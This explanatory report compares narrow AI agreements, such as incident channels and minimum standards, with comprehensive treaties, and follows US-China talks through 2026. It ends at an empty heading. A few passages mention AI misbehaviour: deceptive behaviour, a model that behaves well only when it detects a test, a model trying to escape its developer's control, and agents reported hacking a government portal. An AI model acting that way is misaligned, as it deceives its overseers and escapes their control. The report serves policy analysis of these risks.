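# Minimum standards, information sharing and crisis channels as an alternative to comprehensive AI treaties

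## What is a narrow AI agreement, and what is it an alternative to?

A narrow AI agreement is an agreement between states that covers one or a few specific tasks, such as warning each other of serious AI incidents, and otherwise leaves AI development unrestricted. Its advocates present it as an alternative to a comprehensive treaty, a binding agreement that sets general rules or limits for AI development and creates a body or procedure to enforce them. Both ideas chiefly concern frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at the time or close to it. Private companies in a few countries build these models, but *International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024) pointed out that harm from a malfunction or misuse is unlikely to stay inside those countries' borders.

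Proposals for comprehensive AI governance drew attention first. In spring 2023, three cofounders of OpenAI proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed them. The Elders, a group of former politicians, and Pope Francis each called for a binding treaty. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says enthusiasm for one central institution faded within a year because the problems were too varied and relations between the major powers too complicated. Carnegie expected a patchwork of overlapping institutions instead. A law-review essay, *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), argues for international regimes that each address a discrete problem, and uses AI in armed conflict as its example.

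No comprehensive treaty governs frontier models today, so the clearest picture of one comes from proposals. In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Jianyun Huang of Sun Yat-sen University proposes an intergovernmental body with authority to write binding standards for high-risk uses of AI, monitor whether states comply and help settle their disputes. States would first sign a general framework convention, then add protocols with firmer duties as they agreed on them. Some other drafts go further and would limit the training of the most capable models.

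### The parts of a narrow agreement

Proposals for narrow agreements often include minimum standards, exchanges of safety information, and incident channels. States can adopt any one of these tools without the others.

A minimum standard is a safety requirement that every participating state agrees to impose and may exceed. One candidate on Baker's list would require developers to protect their model weights from theft. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission. Each government would pass its own law to impose the requirement. Civil aviation offers a looser precedent. Huang noted that nearly all states follow the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization. However, the organisation's founding convention lets a state depart from a standard if it notifies the organisation of the difference.

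An incident channel is a designated, staffed line through which governments notify each other of serious AI incidents and ask questions about them. The United States and China agreed to set one up in September 2026. Any channel needs a notification threshold, which is a test for whether a government must report an event to the other side.

Most exchanges of safety information are what diplomats call confidence-building measures. The term comes from arms control and covers steps, such as data exchanges or advance notice, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons or technology. Baker gave an AI example in which a state would notify the others before training of an advanced system began, so that they could discuss precautions. Baker also described a stricter variant in which the other states would have to approve the training first. This would not be a confidence-building measure,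 because a refusal would stop the training. Incident channels also fit the definition, but minimum standards don't because they restrict what developers may do.

Narrow agreements and comprehensive treaties differ partly in degree. Two governments that agree on a rule for securing model weights have a narrow agreement. If they later add rules for testing, training and release, and appoint inspectors, they have most of a comprehensive treaty.

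### Scope and legal form

An agreement is narrow if it covers little, and binding if a state that ignores it breaks international law. Existing instruments show that a narrow agreement can be a treaty and a broad one can be non-binding, although commentators often confuse scope with legal force.

In 2021 UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific body, issued a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI that is voluntary and about as broad as an AI text can be. All 193 states that were then members adopted it. (The United States rejoined UNESCO in July 2023 but had not adopted the recommendation, as Carnegie noted in March 2024.) By contrast, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states concluded in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster, is narrow and legally binding. It deals with little besides warnings about accidents whose radioactive releases may cross a border.

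An AI agreement can also be broad and binding, as the Council of Europe's convention on AI is for states that ratify it. Or it can be narrow and voluntary, like the decision 28 countries made at a British summit in 2023 to commission a joint scientific report on AI.

A government that rejects any general limit on its AI industry can thus still accept a legal duty to warn its neighbours. But a binding agreement usually needs ratification, which can take years or never happen, while officials can put a political understanding into effect as soon as their leaders approve it. A binding agreement may also lack enforcement, so a state that fails to perform its duty under international law may face no inspector and no penalty.

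How many states join an agreement is a separate question from how much it requires of them. Baker contrasted a "comprehensive global agreement" with a "minilateral" one among a few states, and saw good reason to prefer a "minimally viable" agreement that states could conclude quickly. That passage was about the number of participants. A few allies could agree to severe controls on chips and training, while 190 states might agree to do no more than circulate incident reports.

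### What exists at the end of 2026

Four international efforts dominate the field, and none of them yet legally binds the companies that build frontier models.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. By June 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. China has not signed. The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, at least three of them Council of Europe members. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database (*Council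 of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed only one ratification, which the European Union deposited on 15 May. The convention needs at least four more, including three from Council members, because the EU is not a member.

Even in force, the convention would add little to frontier developers' obligations. It lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. The EU declared that it would apply the convention's principles to them through the AI Act, which already imposes duties on firms that place AI systems on the European market. The convention also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, the stage at which some of the most serious concerns about frontier models arise.

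The United Nations has created two AI bodies, neither of which writes rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, independently of governments and companies (CADE, *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). According to Fudan University, its task is to record where scientists agree and differ, without prescribing policy. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others discuss cooperation. Its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, drew delegations from 163 countries and produced a summary by the co-chairs (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, 2026). By November, new co-chairs were preparing a second session (Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting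 the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) concluded that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation, and found no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate AI.

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. They produce declarations with no legal force. Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit, a decision Carnegie called prudent, and the summit commissioned a shared scientific report. The G7 group of wealthy democracies addressed developers of advanced AI more directly in its 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct, but the code is voluntary. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the G7 leaders had executives of frontier AI companies join them at their 2026 summit in Évian, France.

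Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. Neither the United States nor any EU country is among them. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. According to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), China was the first founding member to ratify it, and preparations for full operation were still under way four days later. The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect.

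WAICO shares a name with the body in Huang's proposal but has few of its powers. According to Magliveras's account of the agreement, WAICO covers only civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, building skills, encouraging open-source development and aligning technical standards. None of the listed functions allows it to monitor compliance or requires companies to test or secure their models. Magliveras thought WAICO might adopt binding rules later. Those rules would apply to Chinese developers because China is a member, but not to American developers unless the United States joined.

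### Which tool answers which danger

Proposals for narrow agreements focus on dangers that cross borders and that rival governments all have reason to fear. Carnegie's much longer list of concerns about AI also includes discrimination, unemployment and surveillance. Governments differ more on these issues, and a narrow agreement would normally leave them to national law.

Misuse is the most familiar of the shared dangers. A criminal or terrorist group might use a capable model to break into computer networks or to help make a biological weapon. Minimum standards are the main tool against misuse because an attacker can pick the least protected model in any country and use it against targets in another. Requirements to secure weights make theft harder, and tests before release can show whether a model gives dangerous help. But security requirements don't prevent misuse of a model whose developer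 publishes the weights.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. When the UN panel's preliminary report came out, co-chair Yoshua Bengio cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems and said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, whether on its own or through malicious users (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Baker explained that a list of forbidden uses would miss much of this danger because a system can malfunction or escape control while its operator is using it for a legal purpose. Standards for loss of control therefore have to apply to how companies build and test models. Information exchange matters more for this danger than for misuse because researchers are still learning the warning signs.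 If a laboratory in one country discovers that a model behaves well only when it detects a test, laboratories elsewhere need to know before they rely on the same test.

The third danger is that one government mistakes another country's AI accident for an attack. Suppose that an AI system belonging to a company in one country malfunctions and begins breaking into the electricity network of another. Officials in the second country see an intrusion from a rival's territory, and they may have only hours to decide whether it is an attack. By then a safety standard has already failed, and a yearly exchange of test results comes too late to help. An incident channel lets the first government say that the intrusion was not deliberate, describe what it knows about the system and report what it is doing to shut it down. It also lets the second government ask questions before it retaliates. The channel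 is useful only if the company has told its own government what happened.

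## Why might negotiators choose a narrow agreement?

Negotiators often settle for a narrow agreement because a government whose participation they need refuses anything broader. The United States and China matter most for frontier AI, but they disagree about which dangers to discuss, and neither wants to fall behind. A limit on AI development would also be hard to define and to check. Some of these obstacles favour a narrow agreement more strongly than others.

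### The American and Chinese positions in 2026

On 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that Trump called the technology almost completely good but said it has "bad elements" that need careful management.

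Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had already taken this position at the UN in September 2025, when he rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, interpreted the speech as a sign of scepticism even about voluntary compacts. At the 2026 summit in New Delhi, Kratsios repeated the rejection and urged other countries to build their AI on American technology, according to New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026).

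China's support for global AI governance does not amount to an offer of a comprehensive treaty. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Chinese President Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on the day of the APEC speech, he said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). China has also supported a global governance framework at the UN. But accounts of Xi's remarks mention no limit that Chinese companies would have to obey, and WAICO has no power to monitor developers.

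The summits of summer 2026 showed the same split, which Brookings described as widening. In June the G7 discussed which "trusted partners" should have access to American models, while China's top diplomat called for a global AI cooperation organisation (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). The United States and China could still agree on a text that required little of them. On 2 September, innovation ministers from the G20 group of major economies, including China, issued a consensus statement favouring pro-innovation policy and workforce development (Washington Examiner, 2026, *China built an AI empire for the global south*).

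After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC News that both leaders thought some framework for AI would be positive, at least at a minimal level. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to Reuters reporting carried by the Danish newspaper B.T. (*Trump*, 2026). A comprehensive treaty looks out of reach while the American position holds, but a modest agreement between the two countries does not contradict that position.

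### Disagreement about the danger

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese wanted to discuss US export controls on advanced chips, which they saw as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. Officials had described the meeting as the first of several, but no others followed, according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026).

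The choice of delegates may have been part of the trouble. According to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Better-matched delegations might help, but the underlying dispute has continued. By September 2026, the United States was accusing China of "malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, and China was accusing the United States of seeking an AI monopoly (*A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026).

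A narrow agreement lets governments leave such disputes aside. MacCarthy and Schonander would begin with a short list of risks that both sides can treat as technical problems: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. They would keep export controls, restrictions on open-source models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda.

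Leaving out disputed subjects is difficult because some of them bear directly on the agreed dangers. Almost all Chinese models are open-source, so users can download them, modify them and remove their safeguards without the developer's knowledge. MacCarthy and Schonander favour joint work on making such models safer, but warn against using the talks to press China to restrict them. That advice may keep the talks going, but it excludes one of the more obvious measures against misuse. Disagreement about the danger is therefore a better argument for incident warnings than for minimum standards. Two governments can warn each other about an accident without settling which kind of model is more dangerous, but a standard against misuse has to address open models.

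### Difficulty in defining what to limit

A missile treaty can define missiles by their range and count launchers, but no comparable definition separates dangerous AI systems from safe ones. Many proposals therefore limit training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model.

Compute can be measured, but it is only a rough guide to danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) used it because researchers did not yet know how to classify future AI development as dangerous or safe. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed compute limit gradually lets more capable models through. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, or give it more compute when it answers a question. Scher and Thiergart accepted that a future agreement might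 have to cover those stages too.

Governments negotiating a narrow agreement must still define what counts as a serious incident, but a mistake in that definition usually does less harm than one in a comprehensive treaty. If the notification threshold is too low, officials spend time on trivial reports, and if it is too high, a government can still send a voluntary warning. A badly chosen training limit in a comprehensive treaty could stop harmless research or permit the system the treaty was meant to prevent. The harm from mistakes in minimum standards falls between the two, because a poorly worded safety test can burden companies without making their models safer.

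### When a state keeps a rule

The easier an agreement is to break in secret, the more it depends on states having little reason to break it. Suppose a state gains *g* by breaking a rule and loses *L* if others catch it, which happens with probability *p*. Breaking the rule brings an average return of *g* − *p* × *L*, so the state does better to keep the rule if *p* is greater than *g* / *L*.

The numbers below are invented, and their units have no meaning outside the example.

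| Rule | Gain from breaking it (*g*) | Loss if caught (*L*) | Chance of detection needed (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | 10 | 20 | above 0.5 |
| Duty to report incidents | 1 | 5 | above 0.2 |
| Duty to report incidents, with a smaller loss | 1 | 2 | above 0.5 |

A state gains so little by hiding an incident that, in the first two rows, the reporting duty can work with much weaker checks than the training limit, despite its smaller penalty. In the third row, that penalty drops from 5 to 2, and the reporting duty needs the same chance of detection as the training limit. If *L* fell to 1 or less, the state would be no better off reporting, even if detection were certain.

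The third row may be the realistic one. A government that conceals an incident might suffer some embarrassment and stop receiving the other side's reports, which would matter little if those reports were never useful. The gain from concealment could also be larger than the example assumes, because an honest report might reveal what a secret system can do or give a rival grounds for new trade restrictions. Even a narrow agreement can therefore be hard to keep. Governments can make compliance more likely by exchanging information that each would not want to lose, and by promising not to punish a state for an incident it reports promptly.

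### What checking a training limit would require

Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could check that no country was conducting a training run above an agreed size. To locate the chips, countries would first declare their data centres and keep a register of the AI chips inside. Inspectors would check random samples on site, and cameras could watch for chips leaving the building. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of the millions of AI chips already in use in 2024. New chips would be easier to track because fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced ones.

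A chip could instead prove its location by answering signals from servers in known places. The delay would show roughly how far the chip was from each server. But a state that extracted the chip's secret key could make another chip answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that sufficiently secure chips were at least two years away.

Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. Each data centre could keep a log of its work, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the logged jobs in a facility that both sides trusted. They could also restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could still be used to answer users' questions but could not exchange data fast enough to join a large training run. Finally, the operator would have to show that any unexplained chip time was too little for a forbidden run. Many sites with perhaps 5,000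 chips each might secretly share one run, so inspectors might have to cover fairly small data centres too. They would also face governments that could spend billions of dollars on cheating.

Chip-based guarantees could take over some of this work. *Part III* of a series on the idea (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a secure processor attached to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could certify what the chip had been used for, or block uses that an agreement forbade. Data centres might then need fewer intrusive visits, but rival governments would have to trust the processor, which would require an agreed design, observers in the factories and independent tests of the finished devices. If testers examined one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices. Older chips without the processor would still need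 tracking.

Scher and Thiergart concluded that governments with enough political will could probably verify many AI agreements even at short notice, because physical access can often replace missing technology. However, most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research, and a government would have to admit a rival's inspectors to some of its most valuable commercial and military facilities. A dispute over inspections helped defeat a full nuclear test ban in 1963.

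A duty to report incidents doesn't require anyone to count chips or read a company's code. Some incidents also leave evidence with people outside the responsible country. Hürriyet Daily News mentions one in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked into an Australian government portal. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which Scher and Thiergart considered useful for checking a wide range of claims, could reveal other cases.

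If a model tries to escape its developer's control and the developer stops it, people in other countries may never learn of the near miss. The chance of detection could then be close to zero, and under the inequality a state would follow the reporting rule only if it gained nothing by hiding the event. Compliance is therefore harder to check for these early warnings, which other laboratories could use to avoid an accident, than for damage that has already crossed a border.

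### Unwillingness to give up a lead

A country that believes it is winning has a further reason to refuse limits. ABC News reports that Trump has claimed stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States, and that the leading nation "wins". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Yet he also said that an understanding on human involvement in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

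Aarne and Petrie modelled two rival powers deciding whether to keep an agreement. They assigned a value of 1 to the outcome in which both keep it. In simpler notation than theirs, *U* is the value of winning an unrestricted race, *D* is the chance that such a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and *W* is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins the race if no catastrophe occurs. Losing is worth nothing. A state then keeps the agreement if *U* × (1 − *D*) × *W* is less than 1.

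If *U* is 1.5 and *D* is 0.1, the agreement is stable as long as *W* is below about 0.74. Fast detection keeps *W* down because the other side can resume its own programme before the cheating state gets far ahead. A state that is already ahead makes a similar calculation when it decides whether to join. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning without an agreement, and *U* and *D* are unchanged, racing is worth 1.08 compared with 1 for the agreement, so it stays out. If it believes the chance of catastrophe is 0.2, racing is worth 0.96 and it joins.

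The leader's refusal therefore depends partly on how dangerous it thinks the race is, and evidence could change its mind. Aarne and Petrie added that the trailing state could offer concessions to bring the leader in. But they acknowledged that their model treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Governments would presumably prefer defeat, which makes racing more attractive than the model suggests.

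An incident channel largely avoids this calculation because it leaves both countries free to develop AI as fast as they like. People who want to preserve the American lead can therefore support it. One is Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden White House and wants to tighten export controls. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* pairs targeted talks with pressure on Beijing.

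Some advocates of narrow talks would still limit AI development. McGuire has suggested that the talks aim for some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposed a crisis-management mechanism with agreed red lines on issues such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both ideas too ambitious for the next phase. They wanted a regular technical exchange in which neither side made concessions, perhaps with a promise to contact each other about urgent developments between meetings. Two months later the governments agreed to set up an incident channel, so at least part of Triolo's proposal was achievable.

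### Ratification and speed

In the United States, a president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent. Narrow scope does not help, because a one-page treaty on incident warnings would need the same majority as a long treaty on AI development. Negotiators can avoid the vote by choosing a political understanding, though a later president can easily abandon it. China's legislature took less than four months to ratify the WAICO agreement, so the ratification problem is mainly American.

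An agreement's scope affects how governments carry it out at home. A training limit would probably require new American legislation to bind private companies, and several agencies would have to share the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) points out that neither government has an institutional structure that combines the ability to test models with authority over national security and industrial policy. An incident channel requires fewer offices to cooperate, although governments may still need to pass laws requiring companies to report to them.

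Another common argument for a narrow agreement is speed, because AI can change considerably while diplomats negotiate. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, and three days later the US government restricted foreign access to both models. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount. The UN scientific panel's first report warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI, according to IISD (2026). Large forums also cause delays. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, conceded in July that the UN "is always the sum of 193 member states" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

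How quickly states reach an agreement depends on urgency as well as breadth. States completed the nuclear accident notification convention within five months of the Chernobyl disaster, largely because the disaster gave them a reason to hurry. A similar shock might speed up a more ambitious AI agreement. A comprehensive treaty could also let a technical body update its thresholds, so that states would not have to renegotiate the whole text whenever training methods changed. The stronger case for starting with a narrow agreement is that governments can set up a crisis channel now, while researchers spend the years they need on better verification. That case weakens if governments treat the channel as a substitute for the research.

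### How much to ask, and of how many

Political scientists have long disagreed about what it means when states keep their agreements. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often comply because a treaty requires little more than they would have done anyway. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it changes what states would otherwise have done. Deeper agreements usually give states more to gain by cheating, so they need stronger enforcement. Even perfect compliance with a shallow agreement is therefore weak evidence that states would comply with a deeper one.

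The economist Scott Barrett studied a related problem in environmental treaties. No world government can force a state to join or stay in a treaty, and each state benefits when others cut pollution, whether or not it joins. In Barrett's models, negotiators may have to choose between a demanding treaty with few members and a modest one with many. Barrett sometimes called the demanding kind "narrow but deep", where "narrow" refers to the number of members.

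Barrett's trade-off is probably less severe for frontier AI than for climate change. A few countries contain most of the relevant companies and chips, so a limit on training could achieve a lot with few members. An agreement between the United States and China would cover a far larger share of frontier AI development than the share of global pollution that most pairs of countries could cover. However, the two countries could not solve the problem alone for long if others built large data centres or downloaded capable models.

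The problem that Downs and colleagues identified is harder to avoid. The G20 statement of September 2026 endorsed goals that most of its members already pursued, so their compliance would be little evidence of cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander openly recommend something similar for the US-China talks. They favour "parallel" action, a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which neither government adopts a safety measure only because the other does. Talks on these terms could spread useful methods but could not stop a government from neglecting safety to win a race.

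An incident channel can be worth having even if it is shallow. After an accident that looks like an attack, both governments may want to avoid a war, so they need a reliable way to talk more than they need a penalty for silence. But an attacker could also use the channel to claim that a deliberate attack was an accident, so the other government would need independent evidence before believing the message.

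## What have the United States and China agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel. In 2024 their leaders also affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political commitments that don't restrict which models companies in either country can develop. As of mid-November 2026, neither government had publicly explained how the incident channel would work.

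### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 the two governments agreed to hold formal talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva six months later. Sun (2026) reports in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that they discussed the risks of AI, global governance and other matters of concern to both sides. The meeting produced no joint commitment. The Americans called the discussions "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

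Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the talks modest. Sun was more favourable, arguing that Geneva had made AI a standing item in talks between the governments. But more than two years passed before officials held another meeting devoted to AI.

President Joe Biden and Xi reached a more specific understanding when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the APEC summit. They affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and agreed that both countries should be careful in developing military AI.

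The nuclear commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. If a president ordered a nuclear strike because an AI system analysing radar and satellite data wrongly reported incoming missiles, the order would still be consistent with the Lima statement, because a human made the decision. The United States had gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human involved in the actions that inform a decision on nuclear use as well as those that carry it out. The Lima statement also has no verification, and neither country lets the other inspect its nuclear command systems. Both governments probably gave up little by agreeing to it, because neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

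### From Beijing to Manhattan, May to September 2026

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. Neither government's summary of the summit explicitly mentioned competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. On 19 May, after Trump had left, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told a reporter who asked about AI that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on it. Xinhua's short report, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gives no date or agenda for the dialogue.

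By early September the governments were preparing to meet. Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that these would be the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office, and that Bessent would lead the American side. On Sunday 20 September, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to a Chinese delegation under Vice-Premier He Lifeng. The Chinese did not immediately say whether they accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, but they agreed within the week.

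The officials who negotiated the channel were also negotiating tariffs. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, then in its eighth round. The same round covered tariff cuts and new councils for trade and investment.

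This arrangement helped the governments move quickly, because Bessent and He already met often and could take a proposal straight to their presidents. It also ties AI safety to the trade talks. If those talks broke down, the governments could lose their regular meetings on AI when relations were worsening and misunderstandings were more likely.

### The two texts of September

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The White House issued its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) on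 26 September, with AI as the seventh of its eight points.

| | The White House, as quoted by Yonhap | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The countries "established" them | The countries "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
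| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The passages are so alike that the negotiators probably worked from a shared draft. Both refer to a "next" exchange, presumably because the governments counted the Manhattan meeting as the first. Both also describe the channel as one the countries had agreed to establish, so it did not yet exist in September.

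The most visible difference is the name of the technology. According to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Yonhap reported that Trump had been promoting the new term because he thought "artificial" made the intelligence sound "fake". The Chinese government did not adopt the new term in its list, and the Chinese-language version in CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) uses *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

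The White House uses "superintelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the two texts appear to cover the same events, whether they say "SI incident" or "AI incident". Researchers usually reserve the word for AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. Under that definition, an "SI incident" would be much rarer than an "AI incident", and a break-in by one of today's commercial models might not count.

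For now the difference does not affect what either government must report, because neither passage requires any reporting. The two countries promised to create a channel but not to use it in any particular case. The wording could matter if they later add a duty to notify, because a government that wanted to hide an embarrassing accident could then argue that the system involved was not a superintelligence. A shared definition of an incident would prevent this, whichever name the governments preferred.

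The channel is closer to the American idea of AI diplomacy than to the Chinese one, but China accepted this narrow agreement without giving up its stated preference for a wider one. On 28 September a foreign reporter asked Guo whether China was changing its long-standing support for a broader, multilateral approach. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), Guo replied that the UN should remain the main forum for global AI governance and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States through the new dialogue.

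### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should protect both countries from shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. He also confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

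An exchange of testing methods does not set a minimum standard, because a government that learns how the other side tests its models has no obligation to make its own companies run the same tests. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Bessent narrowed the meaning of "incident" slightly, from incidents of any kind in the September texts to serious ones. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he wanted either side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. This suggests that the channel is mainly for a government to report problems that begin in its own country. However, this is one minister's description, and China's published text contains none of these details.

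In the same speech, Bessent said that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defined relations between their countries. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that he called the frequency of their meetings historic and mentioned another planned for Miami. The two presidents' interest probably explains why officials agreed on the channel so quickly. But an incident channel also has to work when leaders are angry with each other and after they leave office.

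### The Shenzhen meeting and the November exchange

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that the two governments would draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua. Xi urged closer coordination on AI risks but gave no new details about the incident channel.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, but Trump told NBC News only that they shared a wish for some minimal framework. Trump's account is the safer guide, since he was in the room and had little reason to understate a diplomatic success. A general wish for guardrails does not commit either government to a particular rule.

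The understanding Bessent described in November on human involvement in major military decisions would extend the Lima statement beyond nuclear weapons. China's September list contains no such commitment, and one government's description of an understanding is weaker evidence than text that both have published.

It is less clear whether the exchange promised for November took place. EconoTimes described it as still due on 17 November. Yonhap had read "next exchange" in the White House text as probably meaning the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. If the governments count the presidents' conversation, the exchange took place on 19 November and its known result is the vague support for guardrails that Trump described. If they meant a separate working session between officials, it has not been confirmed.

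Presidents are unlikely to settle how an incident channel works. A summit can give officials the authority to set one up, but they still have to agree on contact points, languages, forms and equipment tests.

### What the published texts leave open

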